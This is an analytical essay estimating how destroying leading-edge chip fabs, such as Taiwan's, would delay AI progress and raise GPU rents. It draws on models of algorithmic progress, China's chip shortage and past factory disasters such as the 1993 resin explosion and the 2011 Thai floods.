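The delay depends heavily on the assumed efficiency gain. A three-year freeze would delay progress by about seven months if efficiency improved 50-fold a year, the top of the range that Ho and colleagues give. The delay would be 1.8 years at the 1.9-fold annual gain that Patel and Han found in small models, and the full three years with no gain.

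The 2.5-fold growth refers to all the AI chips in the world, but compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, because companies have also devoted more of their chips and money to each run. If that faster growth would otherwise have continued, the delay rises to 1.4 years. The capability scale gives the same delay. At 0.3 units a year, leading models would take three years to gain 0.9 units, which would normally take them about 1.6 years.

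All of this assumes that researchers would discover better methods as fast as before. If they worked at half that speed, each sixfold gain would take two years. Efficiency would then rise about 2.45-fold a year, or 14.7-fold over three years. That is about one normal year of progress, so AI would be two years behind.

### How much better methods depend on chips

New ideas in AI often look promising but fail in practice, so researchers have to test them, and many tests need a lot of compute. If testing limits discovery, a chip shortage slows progress both by shrinking training runs and by reducing how many new methods researchers find.

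Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this assumption. They measured AI by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Their equation for the efficiency of methods, A, is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ says how much more researchers discover when they can run more experiments, and β says how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of E. It follows that if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

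In OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts that AI able to do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI able to do them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than it otherwise would. If compute is as important as the model assumes, even a slowdown much milder than the one a strike would cause could lead to a long delay. However, these forecasts extend a trend measured from 2019 to 2025, and progress has since sped up.

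If the number of chips stopped growing, the equation implies that progress would slow over the first few years but not stop, because existing chips could still run experiments. The long-run rule, taken literally, implies a complete stop. Suppose that experiments had been growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, and that doubling the number of experiments doubles the rate of discovery (λ = 1). After a freeze, efficiency would rise 3.6-fold in the first year, 2.1-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third. The three-year total is about 13-fold, slightly less than one normal year of combined progress (2.5 × 6 = 15-fold), so the delay would again be about two years. If doubling the experiments raises the rate of discovery by only 41% (λ = 0.5), the delay is about 1.75 years.

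The evidence for the model covers only part of it. Whitfill and colleagues found that larger models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families had longer time horizons, and a single straight line on logarithmic scales explained about 91% of the variation. This result supports the link between training compute and capability but does not test the assumption that discovery depends on experiments, which matters more here. They describe that assumption as contestable and their evidence as less than decisive.

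Software progress depends on researchers' labour as well as compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, modelled its speed as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, times research compute to the power 0.45. Under that formula, if a laboratory's compute stayed flat for a year, its software progress would end up at about two-thirds of the speed it would have reached with 2.5 times as many chips. To make up the difference, the laboratory would need about 2.1 times as much labour. Companies could hardly hire that many good researchers each year, though AI systems might supply the extra labour.

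Methods also depend on hardware because some improvements help only a little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might save 10% of the compute in a small run but 75% in a large one. Past estimates of algorithmic progress include gains of this kind that arrived only because training runs kept growing. If hardware were frozen, researchers would lose some of these gains.

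Davidson thinks the correction is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do. In another of his invented examples, a yearly gain of about 3.3-fold shrinks to 2.5-fold when the new methods get no more compute than the old ones. A similar reduction would turn a sixfold gain into roughly a fourfold one and lengthen the delay at the three-year mark to about a year and a half.

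| Algorithmic progress during a three-year freeze | Progress made, in normal years | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at sixfold a year | 2.0 | 1.0 years |
| Falls to fourfold a year | 1.5 | 1.5 years |
| Runs at half its normal speed | 1.0 | 2.0 years |
| Follows the equation of Whitfill and colleagues (λ = 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 years |
| Stops | 0 | 3.0 years |

The top and bottom rows both look unlikely. Leading companies would hardly use so much compute for research if it contributed little to discovery, and they would still have millions of chips to experiment with. A delay of one and a half to two years seems the best guess for a three-year freeze.

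### Evidence from China

Chinese laboratories offer a partial test, because American export controls have kept them short of advanced chips for years. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, a lead of just over two years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The formula above would put Chinese models about nine months behind if Chinese researchers had equally good methods, and more than two years behind if their methods had suffered in proportion to their lack of chips.

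The actual gap has been smaller than either figure. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, put models from DeepSeek and Alibaba only a few months behind their American competitors. That suggests good engineers can do a great deal with limited hardware.

China's example mainly shows that a laboratory can follow closely behind the leaders with far fewer chips. It is weaker evidence of how fast the leaders themselves would advance without new ones. Chinese laboratories can read published research and study the American models, so they learn what works and avoid many failed experiments. If every leading laboratory lost its supply of new chips, none could learn from better-supplied rivals in this way. National totals are also a crude guide to what any one company has.

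DeepSeek has also had problems that a comparison of release dates can hide. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had postponed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had switched back to Nvidia's chips to train it. The problem was unfamiliar hardware as much as a shortage. Laboratories elsewhere could have the same problem after a strike if the only new chips on sale were ones their software had never run on, though their existing chips would work as before.

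### If AI does the research

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which makes figures from before 2026 less reliable. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models. These measure, on a logarithmic scale, each model's error in predicting a fixed sample of text before the later stages of training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Better methods and more compute can both reduce this error, so the acceleration does not show which was responsible.

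METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect of AI on research at Anthropic. It found that the pace of capability progress there doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, according to O'Shei's *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026). Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR discloses the redactions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and acknowledges that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

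METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. His formula implies that a 2.5-fold increase in research compute would by itself raise the speed of progress about 1.5-fold, which is around 60% of the way to a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

Anthropic's staff have also said informally that AI tools make them twelve times as productive. By the same formula, progress on unchanged hardware would then be nearly four times as fast. The measured doubling suggests that the staff overestimate the benefit, or that they spend more time waiting for experiments. O'Shei favours the second explanation. Engineers who can write and debug code in hours instead of days still have to wait for machines to test their ideas, so faster coding only makes the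 queue longer. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so they would compete for them with their own experiments.

On this view, a freeze would slow progress more now than it would have a few years ago, because hardware has become the scarcer input. But a freeze could slow progress less if AI became able to do all of the research. AI might then improve its own methods faster and faster on fixed hardware, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Whether this happens depends on a quantity that Davidson calls r, the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. If r is below 1, progress fades. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and a chart in his article shows progress accelerating sharply within five to eight months of full automation.

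A strike after full automation, with r above 1, would come too late to buy much time, because the millions of chips already running would be enough to sustain progress. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming in their main model that compute is the only input to discovery. The estimate of one and a half to two years therefore holds only while people, or a shortage of experiments, still limit the pace of research.

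### Attempts to model the loss of Taiwan

Few people have published calculations of how losing Taiwan would change when advanced AI arrives. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that the main effect of a war would be to cut off everyone's access to Taiwanese production, and that China would gain little from any expertise it captured. Another online essay, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, includes a small computer simulation.

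The simulation takes its starting figures from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the simulation, Taiwan's chip production is destroyed in either March or November 2026, which cuts OpenBrain's supply of new chips by a factor of 18. In one version, monthly progress is proportional to the company's compute. In the other, it is proportional to the square root of compute, so four times as much compute only doubles the speed of progress.

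In the first version, with Taiwan lost in November, OpenBrain completes 10²⁹ operations 33 months after May 2025. *AI 2027* had comparable AI systems arriving after 30 months. The delay is only three months partly because OpenBrain already has about six times its initial compute when the invasion begins. The 33-month figure also assumes that American companies keep their chips separate. If the government gave OpenBrain its rivals' chips, its compute would immediately rise 2.5-fold, as much as the world's stock grows in a normal year. On the essay's figures, OpenBrain would then finish after about 25 months, sooner than if the invasion had never happened.

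Pooling could therefore help a single project through a long shortage, while hurting every other company. However, chip supply recovers too quickly in the simulation. Its code lets OpenBrain's reduced supply start growing again at once, by about 3.4-fold a year, which would undo an 18-fold cut in under two and a half years. An ordinary new fab takes three to five years to reach high volume, so the real shortage would probably last longer. Improved methods could also shorten the delay, but the simulation counts total operations and has no separate term for them.

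### When the factories return

AI would still lag behind its old path after chip production resumed. If production returned to its old level after a three-year freeze, the stock of chips would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year, compared with 2.5-fold a year before the strike. If growth later returned to 2.5-fold a year, AI would stay about a year behind indefinitely, even if methods had improved at full speed throughout. If the stock instead grew fivefold a year, the hardware gap would close in about four years, and AI would advance about a quarter faster than normal during that time.

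Better chip designs might supply some of that growth. Engineers could keep improving designs while the fabs were shut, and three years of improvement at the usual 1.6-fold a year would make each new chip about four times as powerful as the last ones made before the strike. If fabs then made as many chips a year as they did before the strike, the world's computing power would grow almost fivefold in the first year. That estimate is probably an upper limit, because some of the past improvement came from newer manufacturing processes, which engineers could not develop properly without working fabs.

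Progress in methods would also recover. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, discovery speeds up again once researchers can run more experiments, and half of any shortfall disappears within months when compute is growing fast. Researchers would also have a backlog of ideas tested only in small runs. Those that work best at large scale, like Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, would improve models once the new data centres opened. A government that struck the fabs to gain time for safety research would therefore get a few years of slower progress, then a period in which AI could improve faster than before the strike.

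## What past factory disasters did to component prices

The world has never lost most of its advanced chip factories at once, so the best evidence on prices comes from accidents and natural disasters at factories that make other computer parts. Since 1993, such events have cut quarterly world output of memory chips or disk drives by between less than 1% and nearly 30%. Prices for immediate delivery sometimes doubled within weeks, although most large buyers faced much smaller increases, and production usually recovered within a few months. After the 2011 floods in Thailand, however, disk drive prices took two years to come back down.

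### The resin panic of 1993

On 4 July 1993 an explosion closed a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The plant made an epoxy resin used in the housings of most chips. News reports put its share of world supply at 60%. Dataquest (1993), a market research firm, put Sumitomo's output at 7,500 of the 16,300 tonnes that Japanese makers produced each year, or 46%.

Prices of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, jumped almost at once. According to Tech Monitor, distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte module that had cost $33 early the week before. A news report quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law* put the average at $89 a megabyte, up from $39 four weeks earlier, with some sellers charging $119.

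Yet chip production had not fallen. North American users had 8 to 10 weeks' supply of resin, and Dataquest expected no effect on the chip industry for four to six months. Jim Handy, a memory analyst whom Branwen quotes, recalled that the industry had identified plenty of substitutes within a week.

In August, Tech Monitor reported that Sumitomo had arranged to replace just over half its usual resin output with purchases from other Japanese producers but could find no more. Dow Chemical had closed its own resin plant in 1991 because the plant was losing money. Restarting it would have cost only $3–5 million, but Dow first wanted Sumitomo to commit to buying five years' output. Industry sources told Dataquest that the Japanese government was monitoring how the resin was used, and that Japanese customers would get it first, followed by American and then Korean customers.

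Sumitomo restarted production before the stocks ran out. That December, the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* reported that no resin shortage had occurred, although fear of one had raised memory prices. But memory chips stayed scarce until the end of 1995. Branwen saw this as a sign that the explosion had long-lasting effects, but Handy said a shortage was already developing before July and that other factors explained its length.

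### Spot and contract prices

The price that doubled in 1993 was the spot price, which buyers pay for immediate delivery. Large manufacturers buy most of their memory under long-term contracts. A Dataquest analyst expected the shortage to add about $30 to the cost of each machine for companies such as IBM and Apple, and $100 to $150 for the hundreds of small companies that relied on the spot market. Even on the spot market, the large companies were paying only about 50% more than in May.

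After a major earthquake struck Taiwan on 21 September 1999, Tech Monitor reported that the DRAM spot price passed $20 within two days, then fell to $10 when Taiwan's fabs recovered faster than traders had expected. Manufacturers with contracts were hardly affected, but small Asian shops that assembled unbranded computers from parts bought at spot prices lost money, and some went out of business.

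Part of that spike came before the earthquake. Four days earlier, Arthur (1999) reported in *Shortage of chips could add 10% to PC prices* that memory prices had quadrupled since July and spot prices had doubled in the past week. CRN's *Five Natural Disasters That Threatened To Break IT Supply Chains* attributes prices of up to eight times the normal level to the earthquake, but that figure probably includes the earlier rise. Taiwan made only about 10% of the world's DRAM at the time.

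Inventories of parts also protected buyers. *Financial performance of supply chains after disruptions*, a study of four PC makers' share prices after the earthquake, found that investors expected lower profits from companies such as Dell that made computers to order. It found no similar effect for companies that built machines in advance.

A fire at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, on 4 September 2013 is a cleaner comparison because analysts had expected memory prices to fall that autumn. The plant made almost one-sixth of the world's DRAM, according to *China fire rattles world chip supply chain* (2013). TrendForce recorded a 44.5% rise in the spot price of a common memory chip in 12 days and expected contract prices to rise by at least 10%.

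After the fire at SK Hynix's Wuxi factory, the contract price of a 4-gigabyte DRAM module rose nearly 20% to $33 by late November, according to Evertiq's *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to recover fully from fire damage*. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Industry Analysis and Outlook-4Q13* (2013) noted that the price stopped rising once SK Hynix and Samsung raised production. TrendForce expected the module to cost $22–24 in 2014, less than before the fire.

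Spot and contract prices can move in opposite directions. In July 2019 the DRAM spot price rose by 24% while the contract price fell by 10.5%. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) explained that contract prices were following supply and demand rather than news, and that the spot market was too small to absorb much of the suppliers' excess stock. A doubling of the spot price after a disaster therefore greatly overstates the rise in the average buyer's costs, because it reflects what buyers without contracts are paying and partly what traders fear.

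### How quickly factories recovered

Taiwan's fabs have restarted quickly after earthquakes. After the 1999 earthquake, TSMC was producing 20% of its normal wafer output on the fifth day and 90% on the eighth, according to Semiconductor Digest. UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, reported in *Return to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment* (1999) that 90% of its machines were back in production after six days. A front-page story in a major American newspaper had suggested that the industry might need six months.

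After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC recovered more than 70% of its equipment within ten hours, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Gangjin Damage' TSMC Equipment 70% Recovered*. TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reported that all TSMC's fabs were running normally within three days and that the company expected to lose about $92 million after insurance. The world lost less than 1% of that quarter's DRAM output. Inventories were ample and demand was weak, so analysts expected the slight price rises to fade quickly, according to I-Connect007's *DRAM Manufacturers Gradually Resume Production*.

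These were tests of restarting, since the buildings and most of the machines survived. They say very little about how long rebuilding would take.

An interruption can also reduce a fab's output after production restarts, because wafers take weeks to process and the unfinished ones can be ruined. Toshiba's Japanese plant for flash memory, which is used for storage, was back at full production two days after an outage in 2010. But according to Branwen's sources, the outage cut the plant's output for the quarter by 20% and the world's by 7.5%.

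Another outage at the same site in June 2019 did more damage. Toshiba's partner, Western Digital, lost about half of one quarter's supply, although nearly all the production lines were running again within weeks, according to AnandTech's *Western Digital*. Estimates of the loss to world flash supply that quarter ranged from one-sixth, in *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage*, to one-fourth, in Blocks and Files.

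Even so, Blocks and Files reported that prices might rise by only 5–10%, and TrendForce expected prices of the newer type of flash to keep falling, though a little more slowly (I-Connect007, *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage*). Contract prices rebounded later that year, and suppliers' stocks had returned to normal by the end of it, according to a TrendForce report carried by TechPowerUp.

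The Wuxi fire damaged equipment, so recovery took longer. The plant made 30,000 wafers in October and 70,000 in November, and was due to return to its full output of 130,000 a month in January 2014. SK Hynix brought in machines from another of its fabs and got suppliers to install new ones in three weeks instead of the usual four to six. It also switched some of its South Korean production from flash to DRAM. It could limit the damage only because it had working factories elsewhere. World DRAM supply fell by 10% in the worst month, but world production capacity was only about 5.7% lower in the fourth quarter than in the third, according to Chai of Digitimes Research.

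### Disk drives after the Thai floods

In October 2011, floods hit factories in Thailand that helped make nearly half of the world's hard disk drives. Worldwide shipments fell about 29% in the fourth quarter. According to StorageNewsletter, the average price of a drive rose from $51 to $66 and was still expected to be $65 in the second quarter of 2012.

The 3-terabyte drive that the online backup company Backblaze usually bought rose from about $130 in September to $249 in November, and Backblaze saw one retailer raise the drive's price from $129 to $349 in two weeks. The company's average cost per gigabyte rose from 4.4 cents before the floods to a peak of 6.4 cents, and did not return to 4.4 cents until September 2013. Industry pundits had expected the market to recover in three months to a year.

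In *Farming Hard Drives*, Backblaze estimated that its drives over those two years would have cost $1.78 million if prices had kept falling as before, and $2.92 million if it had bought the same model throughout. It kept its spending to $2.31 million by switching to other makers, removing the disks from cheaper external drives, and asking employees, friends and customers to buy drives in shops. These measures avoided a little over half of the extra cost, but Backblaze still paid 30% more than it would have without the floods.

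Prices stayed high for roughly a year after drive production had returned to its pre-flood level. According to CRN's *Hard Drive Prices To Remain High Until 2014*, the research firm IHS iSuppli expected shipments to reach 176 million drives in the third quarter of 2012, up from 173 million a year earlier. Branwen records that volumes had recovered by September.

### Branwen's forecasts and the dispute over them

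Branwen used the floods to measure how far the loss of factories can set back a technology. Branwen took Kryder's law to mean that the price of disk storage halves every 12 months. By that rule, the 1.5-terabyte drive that Branwen bought for $51 in March 2011 should have cost about $25 a year later, but an equivalent drive cost $100. That was about four times the expected price, a gap of two halvings, so Branwen concluded that the floods had set progress back by two years.

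By August 2012 a 3-terabyte drive cost $150, or 20 gigabytes per dollar. Branwen then published four dated forecasts, assuming that prices would halve every year from that point but never return to their earlier trend.

| Date | Forecast (gigabytes per dollar) | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 27 | 22 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23 |
| March 2014 | 54 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 |

All four forecasts were too optimistic, and the errors grew. Storage per dollar rose by about 28% a year, but it had to double each year to match the forecasts. In November 2022, Backblaze was paying 1.4 cents per gigabyte, or 71 gigabytes per dollar, which was still short of the forecast for 2014. Branwen concluded that the essay had, if anything, underestimated the slowdown.

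Much of the gap between projected and actual prices probably comes from assuming that costs would halve every year. Backblaze's costs fell by only 45% in the two years to January 2011, well before the floods. At that pace, 20 gigabytes per dollar in August 2012 would have become 36 by August 2014, close to the 33 that Branwen observed. The floods still raised the starting price, but the growing gap afterwards is weak evidence that they also slowed the later fall in prices.

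In 2012 a reader objected that a temporary price rise does not show that drives have become more expensive to make. Because research had continued, the reader saw no reason yet to expect 2013 prices to be above the old trend once the factories had reopened. The reader was right to distinguish price from cost but too optimistic about prices, which in 2013 were only just returning to their 2011 level.

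The main rival explanation is that too few companies were left to compete. Three mergers in 2011 and 2012 cut the number of disk makers from five to three, according to Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi. Supply Chain HQ's *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (2012) blamed the mergers for keeping prices up after production recovered. Branwen accepts that the mergers contributed, and adds that consolidation had made the floods more damaging by concentrating production in fewer places.

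This explanation fits the second year of high prices better than lost capacity does. But the mergers and the floods came so close together that researchers cannot separate their effects using price records alone. Backblaze also wondered whether the shift from PCs to tablets had changed the market. The floods clearly caused about a year of real shortage, and may have given the remaining makers a chance to keep prices high for longer.

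### What carries over to AI chips

Prices would probably jump before AI companies ran short of chips, as memory prices did in 1993. Companies renting GPUs at market rates would feel the increase before those with their own chips or long contracts. Contracts would give less protection in a long outage, because suppliers can't deliver chips that nobody is making. Judging by the disk industry, prices could also stay high after production recovered, because only three companies make 2nm chips and only three make most high-bandwidth memory.

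These price rises cannot be used to estimate how much prices would rise if Taiwan's factories were destroyed. None of these disasters removed even a third of the world's supply for a single quarter, whereas losing Taiwan would remove most leading-edge production for years. Computer makers could also use up their stocks or wait a few months, and they could often replace one company's DRAM with another's. Samsung and Intel could not simply take over production of a chip designed for TSMC.

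There is also less slack now than in 2024. In October 2026, SK Hynix said it expected the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). In June 2026, the company had two fires in under two weeks at its Cheongju site (Tsai, 2026, *Second fire in less than two weeks disrupts SK Hynix's Cheongju chip campus*). It said the first had not interrupted production, but iFeng's *本月之内第二次！SK海力士回应厂区火情* (2026) warned that any real disruption would push up memory prices that were already rising fast.

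Owners would also have less reason to rebuild after a deliberate attack than after a flood. *The Resilience of FDI to Natural Disasters through Industrial Linkages* (2022) found that the floods in Thailand caused no lasting relocation of foreign manufacturers, although the country's central bank had feared they would leave. A company can insure against another flood and rebuild on the same site. After a strike meant to slow AI, it would have to consider that the same government might destroy the replacement too, which would lower the expected return on a new fab.

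## What would happen to GPU prices

If a strike left only a tenth of AI chip production running, renting a GPU a year later would probably cost two to three times as much as it would have otherwise. Purchase prices could rise even more steeply if buyers expected a long shortage, because owning a GPU would save them several years of high rent. Both increases would depend on how much AI companies cut back as computing power became more expensive.

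### Rents and purchase prices

A company that needs GPUs can buy them or rent them by the hour from a cloud provider, and the rent sets a limit on the purchase price. A buyer who cares only about what a chip can earn will pay at most

V = R₁ ÷ (1 + i) + R₂ ÷ (1 + i)² + … + Rₙ ÷ (1 + i)ⁿ,

where R₁ is the first year's rent after electricity and other running costs, R₂ is the second year's, i is the interest rate and n is the number of years the chip lasts.

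The rent on a given chip normally falls as better ones arrive. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, cites an index from the data company Silicon Data in which the rent on an H100 fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, an annual rate of decline of about 29%.

Suppose a chip earns $10,000 in rent in its first year, earns 30% less in each later year, and stops working after five. At 10% interest, it is worth about $22,400. If a strike doubled the first year's rent and kept it at that level through the fourth year, the chip would be worth about $64,900, or 2.9 times as much. If everyone expected the shortage to end after one year, it would be worth only 1.4 times as much. A doubling of rents could therefore raise purchase prices by about 40% or nearly triple them, depending on how long buyers expected the fabs to be out of action.

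Purchase prices would also react faster than rents. They would jump on the day of the strike, even though the number of working GPUs would not have changed and deliveries could continue for up to 16 weeks. Owners can't store unused GPU time, so they would gain little by keeping chips idle until rents rose. But customers would hurry to sign long contracts, and owners would move chips out of the hourly market to serve them, so hourly rents would probably start rising well before deliveries stopped.

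Production costs would do little to hold purchase prices down. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so it sells its products for about four times what they cost to make. According to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, rising costs had already led the company to revise its pricing for its 2028 financial year, even without a strike.

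### How much rents would rise

Economists describe how buyers respond to a price with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage fall in the quantity demanded when the price rises by 1%. If e stays the same at every price, then

P₁ ÷ P₀ = (Q₁ ÷ Q₀)^(−1/e),

where P₀ and Q₀ are the rent and the stock of computing power without a strike, and P₁ and Q₁ are the rent and the stock with one. If a tenth of production survived, the stock after a year would be 43% of what it would have been. The table shows how many times higher rents would be than without a strike.

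| Time since the strike | Stock as a share of the no-strike level | Rent if e = 2 | Rent if e = 1 | Rent if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 43% | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 years | 19% | 2.3 times | 5.4 times | 29 times |
| 3 years | 8% | 3.5 times | 12.5 times | 157 times |

These multiples compare rents with what they would have been on the same date without a strike, not with rents on the day of the strike. If the rent on an H100 would otherwise have fallen by 30% over the year, a rent 2.3 times the no-strike level is only about 1.6 times the rent on the day of the strike.

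The figure of 157 is not a forecast. For prices to rise that much, AI companies would have to spend 12.5 times as much as they would have without a strike, while getting only 8% as much computing power. They would run out of money, or give up on many uses of AI, long before prices got that high. Assuming a constant elasticity is a fair approximation for the first year, but it becomes steadily less accurate afterwards.

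The elasticity is probably near 1 over a year or more. When e = 1, buyers spend the same total whatever the price, as a company with a fixed compute budget would. Tadepalli's formula for software progress also implies an elasticity of 1. A laboratory that followed it with a fixed research budget would spend 45% of the money on compute at any price, so it would buy half as much if the price doubled.

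Demand is also more elastic when an input makes up a large part of the buyer's costs and the buyer can find substitutes. Computing power is one of an AI company's largest costs, and the company could respond to higher rents by using smaller models or improving its software. Because both take time, most companies would have to pay more or turn customers away in the first weeks. Demand would therefore be less elastic at first, and rents could temporarily rise above the level where they later settle.

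### The GPU market in 2026

A surge in demand caused a much milder shortage in 2026. Renters had plenty of choice at the end of 2025, when Crosley put H100 rents at $2.85 to $3.50 an hour, down from a peak of $8. Then sales of AI coding tools rose sharply. In the spring, *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter, and that H100 rents were up 40%.

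Rents rose faster for newer chips. The B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, rented for $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 in late April, according to an index from the GPU marketplace Ornn cited by the investor Tunguz (2026). Over the same period, the rent for the H200, an H100 with more memory, rose from about $2.03 to about $3.15.

Older chips held their value for longer than usual. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks the rates that 75 providers advertise. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, whereas two years of normal decline would have roughly halved it. The median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, and only the oldest group became cheaper, falling from $1.77 to $1.06. The listings change from month to month, so some of these movements may reflect a different mix of chips and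 providers.

Any single figure for GPU rents needs similar care. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% from a month earlier, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, notes that prices for the same part can differ eightfold or more.

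On its November earnings call, Nvidia described a market that was still tight. According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a Chinese news item that the site labels as AI-generated, the company said customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) at twice the original price. Rents on the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60% since its launch. Nvidia has an interest in describing demand as strong, and the H100 indexes do not show a doubling since 2024. A doubling is more plausible for the H200, or for contracts that customers had signed when rents were low.

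By the end of the month, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% in a few weeks, according to a summary of that report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). One cause was a new American export-control order, which left a temporary surplus of chips in the United States. The other was weaker demand, because borrowing had become more expensive and data centres were taking too long to build.

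SpaceX cut its rental price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, although Elon Musk said prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising. The chief executive of Featherless AI, a smaller company, said his company had just signed a three-to-five-year contract at 20% below October's average rent.

Hourly rents fell much less than multi-year ones. On Ornn's platform, the hourly rent for a B200 dropped 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. In another index, reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), rents rose for three of four Nvidia chips in the week to 28 November. The difference makes sense because a multi-year rent depends on what both sides expect over the whole contract, while an hourly rent depends on how many chips are free today. For the same reason, multi-year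 rents would probably rise first after a strike.

The fall in November also gives a rough estimate of the short-run elasticity. American buyers have taken about seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese buyers, so if the export order had redirected all of China's share to American buyers, their supply would have grown by about 14%. That increase alone would have lowered rents by 35% if the elasticity were about 0.3. The true figure is probably higher, because demand weakened at the same time.

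The spring surge in B200 rents also suggests that the elasticity is low. If it were 1, demand for B200s must have outgrown supply by a factor of 2.1 in six weeks. If it were 0.2, demand must have outgrown supply by only 16%, which is easier to believe.

Both episodes make demand across the industry look more rigid than it is. Most GPUs are not for rent in any given week, because their owners are using them or have already rented them out on long contracts. A small overall shortage is therefore concentrated in the few chips still available to rent. Hourly rents could easily rise fivefold in the months after a strike while the average cost of computing power only doubled.

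### Who would gain and who would lose

Companies that already owned a lot of GPUs, such as Amazon and Google, would most clearly benefit, because their chips would immediately become more valuable. If chips were already rented out on long fixed-price contracts, however, the customers would gain until those contracts ended.

Tenants could turn that gain into cash by subletting. Some did so on a small scale in December 2026, when The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers thought some developers had committed to too many servers. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reported that one of the companies subletting was a well-known start-up that earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business. These companies were trying to recover part of what they had paid, but after a strike they could sublet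 at a large profit, and some might earn more that way than from their own products. Their landlords would have just as strong a reason to look for a way out of the contracts.

Start-ups without long contracts would do badly, since they would pay the full market rent while competing with companies that still paid the old rent. Universities would also do badly, because a research grant is usually a fixed sum. If rents were 2.3 times higher, a grant would buy 43% as many GPU-hours as before.

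Nvidia would lose heavily despite higher prices. It earns 93% of its revenue from data centres, mostly by selling new hardware. If it could ship only a tenth as much and charged 2.9 times the price, as in the example above, its data-centre revenue would fall by 71%. It would also have to share the gains from higher prices with the companies running the surviving fabs, which could charge far more for each wafer.

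Phone makers would have trouble outbidding AI companies for the remaining wafers. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was about $51 billion, or $205 billion a year. Dividing that by the roughly 400,000 advanced wafers that the four big American designers used in 2025 gives about $510,000 a wafer, of which about $375,000 was gross profit. This estimate is very rough, since the wafers include other companies' chips and the revenue includes networking equipment. If a wafer made 500 phone processors, a phone maker would have to value each one at about $750 to match that profit. A few expensive phones might still be worth making, but most phones sell for less than $750.

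Car makers depend mainly on chips from older factories, which would survive a strike on leading-edge fabs alone. Their main problem would be new competition for those factories' capacity from phone and PC companies that had redesigned their products to use older processes. Unlike makers of cheap electronics, car makers could afford to pay more, because chips make up a small part of the price of a car and one missing chip can delay the whole vehicle.

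### Memory and other chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) could become cheaper while processors became more expensive. An AI chip needs both, and HBM has few other uses. If the four big American chip designers could get only a tenth as many logic dies and put the same amount of memory on each, total demand for HBM would fall by more than 80%, while the South Korean factories that make most of it kept running.

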